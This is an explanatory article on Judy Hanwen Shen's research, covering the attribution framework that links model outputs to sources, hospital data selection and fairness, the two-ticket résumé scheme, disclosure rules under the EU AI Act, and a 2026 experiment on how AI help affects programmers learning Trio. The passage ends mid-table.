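# Judy Hanwen Shen on data attribution, fairness and AI's effect on skill formation

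## Shen's career and the 2023 framework for tracing model outputs to sources

Judy Hanwen Shen is a computer scientist who studies the data behind machine-learning models and how those models affect the people who use them. She has co-written nearly all of her papers, and their subjects have shifted several times. Her earliest paper listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Detecting Anxiety through Reddit* (2017), written with Frank Rudzicz. The MIT Media Lab lists her as a former research assistant. With Rosalind Picard, Natasha Jaques and others there, she worked on dialogue systems and on how emotional cues may bias the people who label training data.

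Shen published four papers between 2020 and 2023 on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can change what an algorithm releases. At Stanford, she worked on the fair selection of groups and on explanations meant to keep people from relying too much on a model. Her collaborator on these topics was the theoretical computer scientist Omer Reingold, whose *professional activities* page listed her as a PhD student. She also worked at Stanford with Carlos Guestrin, who ran the working group that produced the 2023 attribution paper. In 2024 and 2025, she published papers on training data and fairness, including *The Data Addition Dilemma*. She later joined the Fellows Program at the AI company Anthropic, where her research led to a randomized experiment on programmers learning a new tool with and without AI help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*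 (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment.

Much of this later work is relevant to how people can check a model's output. The 2023 paper deals with one way to help them do so, which is to link the output back to a source.

### Two meanings of "attribution"

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, the training data. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The *loss* measures how badly these probabilities fit the actual next word, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce the loss. Researchers can also compute the loss for a finished answer, where a low loss means that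 the model gives that answer a high probability.

This procedure doesn't record which documents the model learned each thing from. Two groups of researchers worked on tracing outputs to sources anyway, and both called the result "attribution". In natural language processing, the word meant finding a document that supports what the model wrote, like a source cited in a footnote. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues had defined a statement s as attributable to a document P if a reader would accept "According to P, s". In core machine learning, "training data attribution" meant finding the training examples that most influenced the output, whether or not they supported it.

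Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named two kinds of attribution and put them into one framework. A *corroborative* attribution links an output to a source that supports it, while a *contributive* attribution links it to a training document that helped cause it. Theodora Worledge and Shen share first authorship. They presented the work at the ATTRIB workshop in 2023 and published it in 2024 at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

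They argue for combining citations with training data attribution because each is insufficient alone. A citation can show that an answer is wrong, but it gives a developer little help in fixing the model because it does not identify where the error came from. Training data attribution addresses the cause, but its methods can flag documents unrelated to the subject of the output. A developer tracing a false medical claim wants training documents that both influenced the model and contain the falsehood.

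The paper proposes definitions, sorts existing methods under them and recommends uses. It includes no experiments, and its only data is a count of start-ups. Of the 46 companies that the investor Y Combinator listed under generative AI in its summer 2023 class, 41 described using large language models. The framework's value therefore depends on whether its definitions identify the right sources, which readers can check by hand.

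### The six components and the attribution set

Worledge and colleagues use one example throughout. The *input* x is a question, "What is the diameter of the moon?", and the *output* y is the answer, "3,475 kilometers". The *model* M is the function that turns x into y. The framework treats producing an answer and producing its citations as separate acts, even in systems that produce both together.

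An *attributable unit* is a piece of output that needs a source, written z = (x, y, i, j), where i and j mark the beginning and end of a span within y. The definition counts in tokens, the word fragments that models process, but the paper's Moon example runs from 0 to 15, which counts characters. Units are useful because one sentence can make several claims, each of which may need its own document. One of the paper's examples combines the claims that Barack Obama was the US president in 2010 and that he had two children at the time. The set of all units in an output is Z.

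The *attribution domain* D is the collection from which sources may come: the training data, the open web, a company's files, or the documents in the model's prompt. The *evaluator* v takes a unit and a source and returns a score for how well the source counts as an attribution for that unit. With a cutoff α, these pieces define the *attribution set*:

A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

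The set contains every pair of a claim and a source whose score reaches the cutoff. What the set represents depends largely on the choice of D and v. It is a list of citations if D is the web and v checks for support, or a list of causes if D is the training data and v measures influence.

Corroborative evaluators return 1 for support and 0 for its absence, and the paper describes three:

- *Exact match* returns 1 if the span appears word for word in the source.
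- *Valid paraphrase* returns 1 if the span, written out as a full statement, restates something in the source without changing the conditions under which it is true.
- *Textual entailment* returns 1 if the statement logically follows from the source.

Most citation systems of the time were designed to provide sources that entail the output, with human judges or a language model deciding whether they did. All three evaluators compare only text, so their results don't depend on which model wrote the answer. If a different model gave the same answer about the Moon, the same documents would support it.

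### Two ways to measure a contribution

A contributive evaluator depends on the model, and its domain can contain only training data. It compares the real model with a counterfactual one trained on everything in D except the source s. Differential privacy uses the same kind of comparison, between models trained with and without one record. A training method with a strong privacy guarantee keeps that difference small for every record, so contributive attribution should detect little influence from any one of them.

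The difference can show up in the loss or in the answer. The *counterfactual contribution to loss* is how much the loss on y would change if s had been absent. Suppose the model gives "3,475 kilometers" a probability of 0.5, and without a certain document it would give 0.2. The loss on the answer rises from 0.69 to 1.61, so the document scores highly. But loss measures an answer's probability, not its meaning, and the model may still give the same answer without the document if no other answer has a probability above 0.2.

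The paper proposes its own metric, the *counterfactual contribution to the output*, which connects the two literatures by using the test for support as part of the test for cause. A corroborative evaluator checks whether y′, the answer the model would have given without s, supports the original claim. If it doesn't, s counts as a contributor and scores 1; otherwise s scores 0. If the evaluator tests for entailment, a document whose removal changed the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count as a contributor, because the exact figure does not follow from the vaguer one. A document whose removal changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters" would not count, because the claim is the same. An exact-match evaluator would count both.

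Nobody retrains a large language model once for every document in its training data, so researchers estimate the effect of leaving a document out. Influence functions, for instance, approximate how the trained model would respond to a small change in the weight of one training example. All the established methods that fit the definition estimate changes in loss. TracIn, a popular alternative, adds up how far the loss on a test case fell at the training steps that used a given example. Worledge and colleagues exclude it from the framework because it does not estimate what the final model would have done without that example. In 2023, they knew of no method that implemented the output version for language models.

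Three invented documents show how much the evaluators differ. A web page published after training reads "Measured across the middle, the Moon spans 3,475 km." A textbook in the training data reads "The Moon has a diameter of 3,475 kilometers." A railway guide, also in the training data, gives the length of a line as "3,475 kilometers" and does not mention the Moon. In this example, removing the textbook would change the model's answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", and removing the railway guide would change it to "3,475 km". Either removal would raise the loss on the original answer past the cutoff.

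| Evaluator | Web page (outside training data) | Textbook (training data) | Railway guide (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | yes | yes |
| Valid paraphrase | yes | yes | no |
| Textual entailment | yes | yes | no |
| Change in loss | not eligible | yes | yes |
| Change in output, exact match | not eligible | yes | yes |
| Change in output, entailment | not eligible | yes | no |

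Results like the railway guide make training data attribution hard to use. The guide affected the model by making one way of writing a distance more probable, but it doesn't help a reader who doubts the stated diameter of the Moon. Exact match also selects it, for the unrelated reason that it happens to contain the same characters. Only an evaluator that considers meaning rejects it. The web page has the opposite problem, because it is good evidence for the answer but had no part in producing it.

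### What legal and medical users would need

Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who asks a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs corroborative attributions to check the contract against local law, and the best sources may be newer than the model. The lawyer may also want contributive attributions to check that the draft has not borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state or country, which can happen even when the clauses comply with local law.

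A summary of a patient's medical notes should be supported by those notes. If the summary also depends on training documents that a clinician considers irrelevant, the developers have reason to monitor the model more closely, even if the summary is correct. When a system answers medical questions, citations let the clinician check the answer, and contributive attributions help the developers find the training text behind a wrong one.

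The requirements for attributions depend on their use, and the paper groups them into five properties. *Correctness* means that the sources in the set are genuine attributions (precision) and that each claim has at least one (coverage). Low coverage can be informative, since a fact-checker who finds no support for a claim in a trustworthy library learns that either the claim is false or the library is incomplete. *Recall* is stricter than coverage because it requires all the sources for a claim. One good reference is enough to confirm the Moon's diameter, but a claim that a drug works may need every relevant study, including those that found no effect.

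*Relevance* ranks the sources that pass. A function φ scores each pairing of claim and source between 0 and 1, and sources below a threshold r drop out, so a lawyer can put a statute ahead of a blog post about it. *Consistency* means that repeated runs give similar sets of sources; the expected distance between two sets must be below a small ε. A firm that documents its sources to justify its advice, or pays authors according to their contribution, needs a list that doesn't change with every run. Worledge and colleagues found no earlier work measuring consistency directly, and they cite evidence that influence estimates vary more in deeper networks. *Efficiency* covers time and memory, and poor efficiency is the main reason contributive methods lag behind citation in everyday products.

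### Facts that many documents repeat

The output-based evaluator handles the railway guide well but does much worse when training documents repeat the same fact, which is common. Suppose that 500 training documents state the Moon's diameter. Removing any one of them leaves the model's answer unchanged, so each document scores 0 and the attribution set is empty, although the 500 documents together are the reason that the model can state the diameter. Philosophers who analyze causes by what would have happened without them call this problem overdetermination.

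Measuring loss instead helps only a little. Removing one document out of 500 may shift the loss slightly, but a cutoff low enough to catch the shift would also let in a lot of noise. Worledge and colleagues recognize part of this problem, doubting that a single source noticeably influences the loss at the scale of modern training data, "not to mention the output". But they also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated influence in large language models and found that highly influential documents are uncommon but account for most of the total influence on an output. Single-document attribution may therefore work for rare facts and distinctive phrasings, though it works least well for common knowledge.

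The failure matters for two uses that the paper recommends. The first is paying authors whose work contributed to an output. If 500 authors wrote down the same fact, the evaluator assigns none of them a share. The second is complying with GDPR, the European data protection law, when a person asks a company to delete their data. The paper suggests that an empty contributive set can indicate that the deleted data no longer has any influence. But if the training data contains another copy of the person's record, the evaluator will score the record at 0 while the model goes on repeating its contents. The paper calls for high recall in both uses, but recall cannot catch this error because it measures the share of qualifying sources that made it into the set, and the evaluator counts no source as qualifying.

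Shen and her co-authors propose that future work measure the influence of groups of documents, starting with fine-tuning data, the much smaller collection that developers use to adapt a finished model. Removing all 500 Moon documents at once would reveal their effect. But someone still has to decide which documents form the group, and the natural way to do that is to search for those that support the claim, which is a corroborative test. Another option is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all possible subsets. It would give each of 500 interchangeable documents one five-hundredth of the credit. However, calculating it exactly is infeasible at this scale. Shen and her co-authors also class Shapley methods among those that describe an average over many possible models, while a user usually wants to know about the one that gave the answer.

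Worledge and colleagues left it to others to build systems that provide both kinds of attribution. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, partly does this. It finds passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. The institute can offer this because it publishes its models' training data, which most commercial developers do not. In the framework's terms, OLMoTrace pairs the domain of contributive attribution with a corroborative evaluator, exact match. Exact matching would miss a training document that taught the model the same fact in other words. It also can't show that the answer depended on a matching passage, which would require estimating what the model would have written without it.

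## Choosing training data and sharing responsibility for fairness, 2024 and 2025

Attribution starts with a model's finished answer and traces it back to the documents behind it. Shen then studied a much earlier step, when developers choose the data to train a model on. Hospitals often face this choice. A hospital with too few records to train a good model to predict patient outcomes may add records from other hospitals. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) examines when this improves the model and when it makes the model worse.

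### Why more records can make a model worse

Adding records from the same hospital usually improves a model, because a larger sample represents the hospital's patients more accurately. Adding records from a different hospital also introduces *distribution shift*, a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data they use or test it on. The other hospital may, for instance, admit sicker patients or take different measurements. The harm from this shift can outweigh the benefit of a larger dataset.

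Shen and colleagues illustrate the change in composition with two sources. Source A is small and closely matches the test patients, while source B is large and matches them less well. A *divergence*, written δ, measures how far apart two sets of data are and equals zero when their distributions are identical. The developer uses all of A before starting on B. Once the number of records n exceeds the size of A, the training set's divergence from the test data is:

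δ(training, test) = (|A| / n) × δ(A, test) + (1 − |A| / n) × δ(B, test)

Suppose A has 1,000 records with a divergence of 0.1, and B's records have a divergence of 0.5. At 2,000 records, each source makes up half of the training set, and the divergence is 0.3. At 5,000 records, A makes up a fifth, and the divergence is 0.42. The divergence approaches 0.5 as the developer adds more of B.

The paper offers this formula only as an illustration, because divergences don't generally mix in proportion. For f-divergences, the family the authors analyze, the weighted average is an upper limit, so the mixture may be closer to the test data than the formula suggests. They prove that adding a source still increases the divergence if that source is further from the test data than the resulting mixture is, by a margin that allows for this gap. A larger divergence raises only the theoretical upper limit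 on the model's error. The actual error could still fall because the model has more examples, so a hospital can't decide from the theory alone whether to accept another's records.

### The experiment with 12 hospitals

Shen and colleagues tested this on eICU, an open database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. They chose the 12 hospitals with the most usable records and took 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each. They trained over 28,000 models of three types (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network called an LSTM) to predict which patients would die.

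Their main measure was *AUC*, which here is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Replacing a hospital's own training data with another's sometimes helped. On hospital 73's patients, logistic regression trained on hospital 199's records had an AUC 0.06 higher than a model trained on hospital 73's own records. Using hospital 199's records at hospital 338 lowered the AUC by 0.04. Adding another hospital's data also had mixed results. Hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Data that worked well as a replacement also tended to work well as an addition, with a correlation of 0.47. The effects of replacing data were similar across the three types of model, so they probably depend more on the data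 than on any one algorithm.

A hospital choosing three partners from the other 11 has 165 possible combinations, and training a model on each would take a lot of work. The authors therefore looked for an easier way to predict which data would help. The hospitals' demographic statistics varied, with the share of Black patients ranging from 1% to 53% and mortality among men from 1.6% to 9.8%, but the distances between hospitals on such measures had no significant correlation with the change in AUC.

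A classifier that tells two hospitals' data apart worked somewhat better. The researchers train it on records from both hospitals, then use it to estimate the probability that each of the candidate hospital's records came from that hospital. The average of these probabilities is about 0.5 if the two sets of records look alike, because the classifier can only guess, and approaches 1 if they are easy to distinguish. A hospital can compute this average from a sample of records before it trains a full model.

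Higher scores were associated with worse performance when a model trained on one hospital's data was tested on another's, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. The 12 hospitals form 132 pairs of training and test hospital, but each hospital appears in 22 of them, so the pairs are not independent and provide weaker evidence than their number suggests.

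The authors then used the score to choose partners for hospital 199. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with the hospital's own data. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, but adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, despite the larger training set. (The paper's text attributes both results to the "worst" three, but the first "worst" is a misprint for "best".) A mixture drawn from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842.

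This supports the paper's main claim that adding data can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that the score is a good way to choose data. The authors report only two case studies, hospitals 199 and 443, and the score selected the same three partners for both. Those three hospitals may have good records that would help almost any hospital. At hospital 443, the LSTM improved slightly even with data from the three furthest hospitals, so the harm depends partly on the type of model.

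### Better accuracy did not mean better fairness

An overall AUC can hide poor results for a subgroup of patients, so Shen and colleagues also measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any subgroup, and *disparity*, the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup accuracies.

At hospital 443, data from the three closest hospitals reduced disparity from 0.329 to 0.050 and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, the same method increased disparity from 0.198 to 0.448 and lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500, even though overall AUC improved.

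The authors suspect that small samples explain the result at hospital 199. With 400 test patients per hospital, some subgroups must be tiny, and in a subgroup of four, one extra error lowers accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. Neither this result nor the good one at hospital 443 is a reliable estimate of what a larger study would find, and together they give no reason to expect that a score chosen to predict AUC will also make a model fairer. A hospital would have to measure the effect on each subgroup separately, with enough patients in each.

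### Résumés edited by unequal models

In hiring, the problem can arise in the data a finished system receives. Many applicants now use language models to improve their résumés, and some have access to better models than others. If an automated screener rewards the editing, an employer may end up selecting the people with the best model. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy that doesn't require the employer to know who used which model. Shen and three co-authors published the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

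They first measured how much editing changes résumé scores, using 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in a different one. For a product manager job, editing with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified résumés' scores to the level of the unedited qualified résumés. Editing with cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 made little difference on average. A second edit by the same model changed a résumé much less than the first.

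Their remedy, which builds on this last finding, is for the employer to run every submitted résumé through its own language model, score both versions, and use the higher score. This gives each applicant two chances, or "tickets", to pass the cutoff. The second edit adds little for applicants who already used a strong model and more for those who used a weak model or none.

The mathematics is simple for an applicant whose unedited résumé would fail:

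P(accepted) = 1 − P(applicant's edit fails) × P(employer's edit fails)

If the stronger model gets this résumé past the cutoff 60% of the time and the weaker one 20%, the gap is 40 percentage points. An edit by the employer that succeeds 50% of the time raises those chances to 80% and 60%, which halves the gap. With more fresh edits, the gap would fall to 10 points, then 5, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually disappears under their assumptions. Real edits may help less, since later versions of a résumé tend to resemble earlier ones.

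### When the guarantee holds

Cohen and colleagues prove that the second ticket never widens the gap or reduces the share of qualified applicants accepted. They assume that the employer accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified, and that the same cutoff achieves this with one ticket and with two.

The second assumption matters because the employer's model edits unqualified applicants' résumés too. If it lifts one of them past the old cutoff, the employer must raise the cutoff, and some qualified applicants may then fail. The authors show that this can't happen if the employer's model is no stronger than the best one applicants use, because unqualified applicants could already have reached those scores on their own, and the original cutoff accounts for those scores.

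However, the proof that repeated edits remove the gap requires the employer's model to be at least as strong as the applicants' best one. An employer that wants both guarantees needs a model equivalent to the best one in use, but it can't observe which models applicants have. The theory also assumes that both groups have equally good résumés before editing. The second ticket corrects only for unequal editing, not for unequal schooling or work experience.

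The researchers tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers. They randomly assigned half of the résumés to a group with GPT-4o and the rest to a group with a weaker model or none. The employer also used GPT-4o. An open-source program scored each résumé by how closely its wording matched the job description. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result with one ticket, then with two.

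| Job | Weaker group's model | Qualified applicants accepted | Gap between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | none | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| UX designer | none | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| UX designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| UX designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → −1 |

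The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no model. It barely changed the gap when that group had GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered for free at the time. The value of a second ticket therefore depends on how far free models lag behind paid ones, which changes with each release.

The acceptance rates are low throughout. For the project manager job, the employer rejected at least 86% of qualified applicants even with two tickets, because it set the cutoff high to keep unqualified people out. An employer willing to interview a few unqualified people would set a lower cutoff, but the paper doesn't test the scheme under that condition. Commercial screening systems may also behave differently from a program that matches words, and the authors call for audits of real systems.

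### Fairness when nobody knows how a model will be used

The hospital and hiring studies each concern one task, for which researchers can say what a fair result would look like. A *general-purpose AI* model has many uses, most of which its developers have not decided on when they build it. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that regulators can't specify fair outcomes for such models in advance, but can specify what companies must find out and whom they must tell.

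They distinguish harms at three levels. At the model level, a speech recognition system may make more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, a court may rely on its transcripts, so the errors enter the official record and affect a judge's decision. At the society level, many such decisions add up to unequal access to health care, work or justice. Reusing one model can make this worse, since a person it misjudges may meet the same error when applying for a job, a home and a place at university.

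The paper divides responsibility between two kinds of company. A *provider* makes a model available to others, and a *deployer* builds it into a product or uses it internally. Raman and colleagues want providers to:

- study how their decisions in training a model affect fairness in later uses, or disclose enough for outside researchers to do so;
- disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source.

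Deployers are closer to the people affected. They should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system stores and uses personal information, and what people use it for. They should also evaluate the system before and after release, using real and synthetic data, and allow outsiders to test it. These methods find different problems; for example, a benchmark can reveal a gap in accuracy before release, but it can't show how a court clerk will handle a faulty transcript.

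### Why the authors don't prescribe outcomes or clean datasets

A familiar outcome rule requires a system to select people from each group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's. Such a rule makes sense for a hiring tool, but not for a model that also translates letters and writes code. Raman and colleagues accept outcome rules in laws about particular fields, but object to applying one rule to the underlying general-purpose model.

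They also doubt that providers can secure fairness by curating the training data. Researchers don't yet know how reliably bias in a model's original training data carries over after a deployer adapts the model. Removing offensive material can destroy useful abilities. A model trained never to produce racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes. The authors still expect providers to deal with flagrant cases, such as a dataset in which every image of a group is degrading.

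*The Data Addition Dilemma* gives some support to this position. On a single task, the same way of choosing data reduced disparity at one hospital and increased it at another, so nobody should expect to predict how a dataset will affect thousands of unknown tasks. For now, Raman and colleagues don't ask companies to disclose their pretraining data, partly because nobody knows how to interpret it. That leaves outsiders without the data they need for contributive attribution.

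### What disclosure can't do

Raman and colleagues concede that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. They say that published audits have led companies to change or withdraw their systems in only a handful of cases, and that market pressure is insufficient without regulation. Their proposal covers what companies should find out in much more detail than what they must do next. They suggest that deployers could be required to fix incidents that users report. But users rarely notice a small, systematic disadvantage, and the proposal relies on further audits for that kind of harm.

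Collecting group labels can also expose people to surveillance, but a deployer can't measure accuracy by ethnicity or sexual orientation without knowing who belongs to which group. The authors mention noncitizens and queer people as groups for whom disclosure may be unsafe. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing it separately and restricting access to auditors and public agencies. These precautions reduce the risk if the government respects them, but the authors acknowledge that demands for transparency could increase surveillance where oversight is weak or the government is coercive.

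The two-ticket scheme avoids part of this problem because the employer treats every résumé identically and needs no labels to run it. An employer who wanted to check whether the scheme had narrowed the gap would still need to know which applicants had which model.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Raman and colleagues write that the EU AI Act's criteria for high-risk systems emphasize health and safety "rather than directly addressing biases and inequities". This understates what the law covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page defines high-risk uses as those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

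Legislators did soften the Act's rule on datasets, as the paper says. A draft required data to be representative and free of errors, while the final text requires it to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. But the final rule still requires providers to curate data, and it applies to high-risk systems, whose purpose the provider knows. It therefore fits the paper's own distinction between particular fields and general-purpose models.

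Since the paper appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, has added an Article 4a on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also allows it for deployers and for providers of other systems and models, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for such strict limits in January, the National Law Review reported.

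Article 4a makes part of the paper's proposal easier to carry out by giving deployers a legal basis for comparing results across ethnic groups. But companies that use this permission may not let other parties access the sensitive data, which conflicts with Raman and colleagues' suggestion to reserve demographic data for auditors and agencies. A company could presumably still publish accuracy figures for each group, though an outside auditor could not use the article to obtain the underlying records. The article also does not require deployers, or providers of systems outside the high-risk category, to look for bias.

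The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One of the postponed duties resembles the disclosure that the paper recommends. When a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to share technical documentation and known failure modes with that company, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. Only that company receives the information, so this part of the Act does not give researchers or the public the list of deployers that Raman and colleagues wanted providers to disclose.

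## The 2026 experiment on AI assistance and learning to code

In a 2026 paper, Shen and Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, asked whether an AI assistant helps programmers finish a task sooner when they must learn something new to do it, and whether those programmers learn less along the way. Shen and Tamkin expected the assistant to speed up the work but reduce *skill formation*, their term for gaining a new skill while doing a task.

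### Earlier results on speed

Most earlier research measured output. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to build a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, finished 55.8% faster. Shen and Tamkin also cite a 26.8% rise in output at large software companies, and several studies in which the least experienced workers, who also have the most left to learn, gained the most.

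Results for experienced developers were less favorable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that in early 2025 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. In later data, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the later data unreliable because some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These studies measured the speed or amount of work and did not test what the developers learned from it.

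### Learning Trio in 35 minutes

The experiment used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because it is easy to use, less widely known than the main alternative, and based on ideas that a fluent Python programmer may not know. One of these is the "nursery", a block of code that starts several jobs and doesn't end until they have all finished.

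The researchers recruited participants through a crowd-working platform and paid each a flat $150. Everyone had more than a year of Python experience, wrote Python at least weekly, had tried AI coding help and had never used Trio. Fifty-three people finished. The researchers excluded one who had left four quiz questions blank, which left 26 in each group. The session had three main steps:

1. *Warm-up.* Everyone did a short Python exercise without AI, adding a border around a list of strings.
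2. *Trio tasks.* Everyone had at most 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Both groups had instructions, starter code and web search. One group also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see the participant's code and write a full, correct solution on request.
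3. *Quiz.* Everyone answered 14 questions worth 27 points, without AI.

On the quiz, participants had to explain what code does, work out why it fails, or show that they understood Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because participants would have lost points for small syntax errors. According to Anthropic's post announcing the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could.

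### What the pilots changed

The researchers ran four pilot studies before the main experiment. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, pasting in the instructions and copying out the results. The second, with 107 people, had stricter warnings, but about 25% of the control group still used AI. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens and check that the control group was not using AI.

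Recordings from the third pilot, with 20 people, showed participants scrolling between quiz questions and working out answers from code shown elsewhere in the quiz, so the researchers split it across several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because AI users had completed more of the five in the time allowed and so had seen more of Trio, which made the two groups' scores hard to compare.

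In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, AI users were much faster and scored much lower. But only 60% of the control group finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. Several participants lost time on ordinary Python syntax, such as the try/except blocks that catch errors, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main study.

The hints made the quiz a cleaner test of learning Trio, but they also removed a kind of help the assistant had been providing, so the main study's speed comparison leaves out some of the time AI might save a programmer on an ordinary job.

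### Lower scores and an uncertain effect on speed

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a *Cohen's d* of 0.738. This statistic divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within the groups:

d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation

Dividing the 4.15-point difference by the effect size of 0.74 gives a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the control group would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time.

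The *p-value* was 0.010, meaning that if the assistant had no effect on scores, a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, of about 1 to 7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores in this setting, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

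Shen and Tamkin registered their grading rubric and exclusion rules before the main study, which limited their freedom to adjust the analysis afterward. They planned the sample size around an effect size (d) of 0.85, half that of the last pilot, because small pilots tend to overestimate effects.

Random assignment left some differences between the groups. The AI group was faster on the warm-up, taking 6.5 minutes compared with 8 for the control group. Six people in the control group had full marks on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (d = 0.725, p = 0.016). The paper doesn't report an adjustment for the earlier test, which would have been a more useful check because that test is closer to the subject of the quiz.

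AI users took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.391). This is weak evidence that the assistant saved no time, because the result is also compatible with AI saving six or seven minutes, or adding two or three.

The time limit probably hides part of any time saved by using AI. Four control participants had not finished the second task after 35 minutes, while every AI user had. If the researchers recorded those four times as 35 minutes and each person needed another ten, the control group's true average would be about a minute and a half higher, and the gap would be three and a half minutes instead of two. The difference in completion rates doesn't establish that AI helped either, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time.

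### The 17% figure

Shen and Tamkin describe the 4.15-point gap as a 17% difference in score, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. The text of Anthropic's post gives averages of 50% and 67%, a difference of 17 percentage points, or about 4.6 points out of 27. But the post's written description of its chart gives about 50% and 65%, which agrees with the 4.15-point gap.

The post also says that the AI group "scored 17% lower", which is wrong as a relative change on either set of averages. A fall from 67% to 50% is a drop of about 25%, and one from 65% to 50% is about 23%.

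Shen and Tamkin posted a second version of the paper on February 1, 2026, but the only changes they list are corrected typos in the participant table and a corrected link to the preregistration, so the discrepancy remains. About 15 percentage points is the better figure because it follows directly from the reported difference in points. The correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ranges from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

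### Did the errors teach the control group?

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suggest that control participants got better at debugging because they had to do more of it. The median control participant encountered three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten were in the AI group.

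The control group also ran into more errors specific to Trio. For example, an asynchronous function doesn't run unless the programmer writes the keyword "await" before the call, and Python issues a warning if it is missing. Someone who works out the cause of that warning has learned one of the concepts in the quiz.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers didn't vary how many errors participants encountered. The breakdown by question type was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't registered it in advance, and it divided only 14 questions among three types. The paper's abstract nonetheless lists conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging as abilities that AI use impairs. The main comparison supports the claim that AI use lowered total scores, but it can't establish a separate loss in each ability.

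Participants' own reports fit the main result. The control group felt they had learned more, and one AI user wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." AI users found the tasks easier than the control group did, but the quiz about as hard.

### Six ways of using the assistant

In another exploratory analysis, Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, based on what the users asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent coding.

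| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
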